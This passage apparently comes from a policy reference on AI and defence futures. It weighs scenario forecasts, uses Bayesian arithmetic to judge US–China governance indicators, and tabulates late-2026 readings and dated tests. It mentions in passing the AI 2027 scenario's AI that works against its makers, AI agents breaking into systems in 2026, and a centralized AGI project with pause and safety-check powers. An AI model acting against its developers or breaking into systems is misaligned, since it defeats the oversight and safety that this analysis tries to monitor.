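So far the grades cover only a few months of predictions about technology and business. In the scenario, China's theft of a model, the AI that works against its makers and the fraudulent treaty all come in 2027 or later, and some of these claims may be hard to grade even then. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade a model as "aligned" until something goes badly wrong. A defence planner can therefore learn something from the record about how fast AI may improve, but almost nothing yet about what states will do with it.

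### Whose futures, and which decade

Americans and their allies wrote nearly all the scenarios that circulate in English. IST questioned only people in the United States, and Sarma and colleagues exclude comparisons of national strategies from their review. Most of these futures show China as its rivals imagine it, stealing models, cheating on treaties or attacking before it is too late. The United States does some of these things too, but the writers usually explain its reasons at greater length.

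Chinese officers also write about future war. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, reported in 2017 that some expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which people could no longer keep up with machines. That is close to the danger IST's respondents ranked first. China's leaders have set military goals for 2035 and the middle of the century, so their planners have reason to think about the years around 2040. Such planners might begin a scenario with American chip controls and ask when the United States would use its lead. The scenario would have its own biases, but readers would learn more from it about which American moves look to China like preparations for an attack than they would from another Western account of Chinese motives.

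The other gap is in the 2030s. Most AGI scenarios stop by 2030, and the defence studies of 2040 contain little about AGI. The practitioners' median dates, 2032 for AGI-like systems and 2038 for superintelligence, fall in between. Three of the five Canadian futures have superintelligence by 2030, eight years before the practitioners' median. If the practitioners are roughly right, the most important years have the fewest detailed scenarios, even though navies will be using ships ordered in 2030 throughout those years.

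### When a scenario is a fair test of a plan

Scenario writers can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that a scenario can test a plan without coming true. Preparing for a hard case often produces tools that also help in easier ones. For example, an army that practises fighting without its networks is better prepared for an outage, whether it is caused by a superintelligence or a cut cable.

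The reply works when preparation is cheap and does little harm if the scenario never happens. Suppose a measure costs C and would save B if the scenario, which has probability p, came true. The measure is worth taking when pB > C. With a cost of 1 and a saving of 20, any probability above 5 per cent justifies the measure, so a planner need not settle whether the true figure is 10 or 40 per cent.

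Some measures also do harm in the other futures. A state that builds weapons able to strike without human approval, in case its rival does, may cause the rival to do so. If this harm is H, the measure is worth taking only when

pB > C + (1 − p)H.

With H at 2 and the other numbers unchanged, p must be above about 14 per cent. A five-step story with a probability of 17 per cent would then justify the measure, but one at 10 per cent would not. A planner making a choice like this has to estimate how likely the scenario is, even if it is described as "only a scenario". The same applies to a government choosing between the Canadian scenarios' conflicting advice on AI adoption.

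The defence also fails if every scenario in a set shares the same mistake, such as assuming that the leading AI will always need giant data centres. It fails too when writers present a scenario as a forecast to win attention, then say once its dates slip that they never meant to predict anything. *AI 2027* has mostly avoided this by publishing grades for its predictions, including the poor ones. Defence ministries rarely do the same, although the British study of 2040 and the US Air Force's four futures contain many claims that readers could check in 2030.

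## Which signs would show the path the world is on?

To judge before 2040 which scenario the world is heading for, governments need indicators, which are events or measurements that are more likely in one scenario than in another. Most news about AI and armed forces is a poor indicator because it would be about as likely whether the world was heading for an agreement or an unlimited race.

### What makes an indicator useful

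A useful indicator is much more likely to appear on one path than on another, is visible to outsiders, and appears early enough for a government to act. A missile strike on a rival's data centre would be clear evidence of unrestrained rivalry, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an indicator is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst considers only two paths and gives verified agreement a 25 per cent chance and unrestrained rivalry 75 per cent. The United States and China then issue a joint statement on responsible AI. The analyst thinks such a statement had an 80 per cent chance on the path to agreement and a 50 per cent chance on the path of rivalry, since rivals issue friendly statements too. The chance of agreement rises to

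(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 0.35.

Now suppose that instead of issuing a statement, each country admits the other's inspectors to its data centres. The analyst gave this a 20 per cent chance on the path to agreement and a 1 per cent chance on the path of rivalry. The chance of agreement rises to

(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.01) ≈ 0.87.

Inspections are less likely than a statement on both paths, but they are better evidence of which path the world is on. They are 20 times as likely on one path as on the other, while the statement is only 1.6 times as likely. A government can easily issue a statement, but few would let a rival into a sensitive site without a serious reason.

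A lack of inspections is much weaker evidence. If the period ends without any, the chance of agreement falls only from 25 to about 21 per cent, because inspectors would probably not have arrived by then even on the path to agreement.

Analysts can also count the same evidence several times. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. If each meeting had produced a friendly statement on AI, an analyst who treated the three statements as independent would have raised the chance of agreement from 25 to about 58 per cent. But leaders who both want a trade deal are likely to issue all three statements, so the second and third add little evidence.

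Loose definitions also make a sign less informative. Suppose that when no real inspection takes place, there is a 5 per cent chance that the press mistakes a guided tour for one. A news report of inspectors would then raise the chance of agreement to about 57 per cent instead of 87. Analysts should therefore decide beforehand what counts as an inspection, for example by requiring that inspectors choose which halls to enter and bring their own instruments.

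The faster AI changes, the earlier a sign must come. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of tasks that AI can finish grows about tenfold a year. Sarma and colleagues at RAND think annual reviews would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s. They recommend following several imperfect measures in real time, much as financial firms follow markets.

### RAND's two triggers

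Sarma and colleagues also want governments to choose, in advance, events that would make them reconsider their plans. Their two examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on plans that assume slow progress.

AI may pass the software threshold soon. If the best models can finish tasks of about one working week and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach two weeks by about March 2027 and four by about the end of June. RAND's proposal doesn't specify how many weeks the projects must last or how often the AI must succeed. Real projects are also messier than METR's tests, because customers change their minds and nobody can score the results automatically.

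The research threshold is harder to measure. "More than half" could refer to working hours, experiments or lines of code, and a company could pass it by one measure but not another. Passing it also wouldn't prove that progress had sped up much, because people would still do the rest of the work at their old speed. Sarma and colleagues add that companies may need more automation just to maintain their current pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic is more helpful here because it concerns results, but it covers only one company.

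The RAND researchers warn against treating such thresholds as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to challenge it for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People also dispute what a threshold means once AI crosses it. These are good reasons not to make sabotage or a halt to research automatic, but governments can easily ignore a threshold that has no consequences. They could attach a deadline to it, so that a defence ministry would have a month to state which of its assumptions still held.

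Indicator readings also go out of date quickly. RAND's table of indicators puts the leading models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but another chapter of the same publication reports that one model scored about 85 per cent in February 2026.

### Fifteen indicators in late 2026

Analysts have to watch governments' actions to tell which of the four governance paths the world is on. Neither RAND trigger helps much with this, because AI that can work alone for weeks might arrive during a race or under a treaty. The triggers mainly show how much time governments have.

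The American government's actions in the autumn of 2026 fit different paths. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand the military's use of AI and drones. The understanding with China on human control followed seven weeks later, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred term for AI. Two Senate bills from June, meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI, had not passed. Their passage would be better evidence than any of these remarks, because a law is harder to take back.

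Evidence about weapons in the field is thinner. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an Amnesty International official said there were growing reports that armed forces were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. Both organisations campaign for a treaty, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but they also follow these weapons closely.

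The clearest recent action is a US restriction on chip exports. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Washington announced a rule on 16 November that requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres abroad.

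The choice of indicators in the table, and of the changes that would matter, is this reference's own, apart from RAND's two triggers.

| Group | Indicator | Reading in late 2026 | Change that would matter | Path it favours | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability and the gap | Length of software task AI can finish alone | About one working week (METR) | Several weeks, RAND's first trigger | None by itself, but it leaves less time on all of them | Test tasks have clearer goals than real projects |
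| | Automation of AI research | Anthropic's models improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (METR) | AI does over half the research, RAND's second trigger | Unrestrained rivalry, or dominance if only one country gets there | Automation may only keep up the old pace |
| | American lead over China | About seven months (African Futures and Innovation) | A lead of two years or more that keeps growing | Dominance by one power | Test scores leave out the number of chips and how well armies use AI |
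| Military adoption | Weapons that choose their own targets | More reports of deployment (Human Rights Watch), though public information often doesn't show what people decided (Anews) | A government admits routine use | Unrestrained rivalry | An attack can look the same with or without human approval |
| | Authority to use force | US plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd) | Orders that let units attack without human approval | Unrestrained rivalry | A new command may mostly buy drones that people control |
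| | AI near nuclear command | Biden and Xi's 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons | Automated retaliation, or joint limits on warning software | Unrestrained rivalry if they automate, managed rivalry if they agree limits | Armed forces keep these systems secret |
| Secrecy and state control | Outside access to laboratories | METR assessed Anthropic, with heavy redactions | Regular access for foreign experts | Verified agreement | Companies choose what visitors see |
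| | Control of the leading laboratories | Companies run them, and the Pentagon has put pressure on Anthropic | A national AGI project | Depends on the project's rules | Outsiders may see the budget but not the orders |
| | Chip controls | New US licences for shipments to five countries (HeadTopics) | Washington eases controls in return for checks, or China cuts off minerals | Verified agreement if they trade, unrestrained rivalry if they retaliate | Domestic politics may decide the timing |
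| Diplomacy | Limits on military AI | A spoken understanding with no written text (VOA) | A joint text that defines a major military action | Managed rivalry | A vague text may change nothing |
| | Inspection of a rival's data centres | None known, and no explanation of how anyone would monitor even the spoken understanding (TechRadar) | Inspectors bring instruments and choose where to look | Verified agreement | A guided tour may pass for an inspection |
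| | Rules on autonomous weapons | Two more years of work in Geneva (Anews) | The main producers accept binding limits | Managed rivalry | States may ban only weapons that nobody wants |
| Response to accidents | The US–China incident channel | Announced without a starting date (InfoCom) | A call gets a technical answer within hours | Managed rivalry | Governments may keep calls secret |
| | Duty to report accidents at home | Both countries still need one, according to the China specialist Paul Triolo (VOA) | Laws with similar thresholds in both countries | Managed rivalry | Companies may stop looking for problems they would have to report |
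| | Reaction to a serious accident | The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 led to talks but no limits | Both countries restrict the same activity | Verified agreement | One side may comply only until the alarm fades |

None of the current readings gives much evidence that the world is heading toward a verified agreement. Over the next few years, the indicators are more likely to help show whether the rivalry will be managed. For that purpose, the incident channel and limits on nuclear warning software deserve more attention than another summit statement, because both would require armed forces or companies to change their routines.

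Even the incident channel will be hard to judge until the two governments define an incident. Triolo told VOA that one likely reason to call would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-ins of 2026 might well have led to calls under Triolo's standard, but most probably would not have under Chan's. Five years without a call could therefore mean that AI had become safer, that the threshold was too high, or that governments preferred not to call.

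### Tests with dates

Some indicators are events with a set date, which makes it easier to notice when one fails to happen and to learn from that. Suppose that a planned round of AI talks has a 90 per cent chance of taking place under managed rivalry and a 60 per cent chance under unrestrained rivalry. Analysts should learn more from a cancellation, which is four times as likely under unrestrained rivalry (40 per cent against 10), than from the talks going ahead, which is only 1.5 times as likely under managed rivalry.

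These are the main tests ahead:

- **27 November 2026.** The United States and China have planned their next round of AI talks for this date, according to United Daily News. Useful results would include a definition of an incident, a starting date for the channel and the names of the offices that will answer. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes Bessent as also expecting exchanges on how to keep human judgement in command of AI.
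- **Late November 2026.** China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States runs out. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes this as a test of China's resolve after the new chip rule.
- **December 2026.** Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. They could put the understanding on human control in writing. In Shenzhen they promised an action plan for "strategic stability", and a plan that mentioned military AI would be more informative than one that left it out.
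- **January 2027.** The trade truce expires on 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce ends and the AI talks continue, that would be good evidence that both governments value the talks for their own sake. Democrats also take control of both houses of Congress that month. HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実* reports that they want stricter controls on technology exports, though they may restrain Trump on tariffs.
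- **First half of 2027.** On the present trend, AI would pass RAND's software threshold.
- **2028.** The group of government experts in Geneva must recommend what legal form new rules on autonomous weapons should take. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) notes that the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. A non-binding text would fit almost any path. A binding one that Russia and the United States both accepted would be strong evidence of managed rivalry, provided it covered weapons they actually use.
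- **Late 2028 to 2029.** Trump has suggested that the United States could sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Conditions on where the chips go would matter more than the sale. A new American president also takes office in January 2029 and will have to decide whether to keep the dialogue.
- **2031.** The weapons convention should hold its next review conference, since these take place every five years.

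Almost nothing is scheduled after that, although the American practitioners' median dates for both AGI-like systems and superintelligence fall later. Governments could create some later tests, for example by requiring a review every two years in any agreement they sign.

### Signs that point both ways

Export controls look like clear evidence of rivalry. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and China can retaliate through its control over the supply of rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. HeadTopics, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that despite the trade deal, Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 75 per cent lower than before China restricted them.

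But controls could also help bring about an agreement. A licensing system collects some of the sales records that monitors would need, and tighter controls would give Washington something to offer in return for checks. If tighter controls are 90 per cent likely on the path of rivalry and 70 per cent likely on the path to agreement, seeing them lowers the estimated chance of agreement only from 25 to about 21 per cent.

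The details of the export controls are more useful signs. A licence that requires the buyer to report each chip's location would make later inspections easier, while a flat ban might push buyers towards smugglers. Analysts could also watch how many of the permitted chips China buys. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that American licences permit, because China was building its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If Chinese factories catch up, American controls will lose much of their value as a bargaining tool, and analysts will learn less from American sales records about the chips in China.

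The timing of controls can mislead too. Trump put off tougher limits before the Shenzhen meeting and told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain chips. A Chinese analyst who read each delay as restraint and each new rule as hostility would mistake what was partly a dispute among US officials for a single strategy.

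A national AI project is an even more ambiguous sign. In 2024 an American congressional commission called for a race to AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the secret effort that built the atomic bomb. The Chinese government would find it hard to see such a project as anything but a threat.

Yet a project could also make stopping easier. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the United States might run such a project more safely, without arguing that it should run one. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of a new model. Staff and leaders could order an emergency pause, and the project would have to pass fixed safety checks before each new stage. One division would prepare for negotiations with rivals, and another group would develop technology to check compliance with a future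 agreement. The government might also use its emergency powers to reserve computing power for the project, which would give inspectors fewer sites to visit.

A project built to win the AI race and one prepared to stop could look alike from outside for the first year or two, because both would hire the same engineers, buy the same chips and work in the same secrecy. The budget for verification technology would help tell them apart, as would a law giving the board its power. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to keep the option of abandoning the race if the AI proves too hard to control. A rival would have more reason to believe the project might do so if the government published the conditions for stopping.

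### What secrecy hides

The most informative indicators in the table are also among the hardest to observe. Outsiders can count summit meetings, but they can't see how much of its research a company has handed to AI, or what an army lets its software do without approval. Sarma and colleagues write that the most informative evidence about AI's role in research is in companies' records of code, experiments and productivity.

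AI may also remove some of the signs that intelligence agencies have relied on. Pruet and colleagues point out that scientific progress has needed many people and large investments, which gave other states some idea of what was coming. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the research had probably become secret. If AI can make an important military discovery inside a data centre, there may be no group of scientists who reveal the work by ceasing to publish. Agencies would have to look for other signs, such as a data centre that uses more power than its customers' computing would explain.

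An absence of reports about secret AGI projects is only weak evidence that the world is on the path to agreement if outsiders would detect few of them. Suppose that such a project has a 50 per cent chance of existing on the path of rivalry and a 5 per cent chance on the path to agreement. If outsiders discover one project in ten, an analyst who hears of none should raise their estimate of the chance of agreement from 25 to only 26 per cent. If outsiders discover nine in ten, hearing of none should raise the estimate to about 37 per cent. Better monitoring is therefore valuable even when it finds nothing, which gives a country that is obeying an agreement one reason to welcome inspectors.

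Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures that governments could start tracking. "National Inference Compute" would measure how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would measure how long the country would need to turn its chips to a national purpose once it decided to. A country with many chips spread among private firms might have high capacity but be slow to mobilize it, and speed might matter more in a crisis. But a state that fears attack may want to hide or exaggerate both numbers.

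Publishing a measure can also make it less reliable. Once companies know that a test counts, they train for it, and a government that knows its rivals watch for friendly statements can issue more of them. Analysts can reduce the problem by using several indicators that would be hard to fake together. To appear to be slowing down, a country would have to cut its power use, leave chips idle and keep its researchers from working on stronger models, and those steps would largely slow it down in fact.

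Companies could start using a common format to record how much of their research AI does, as Sarma and colleagues propose, and keep the figures private until governments agree on how to share them. No company has much reason to go first, since the figures could help a competitor or attract a regulator's attention. The researchers therefore expect that starting the records may require an industry-wide commitment or a government-led arrangement.
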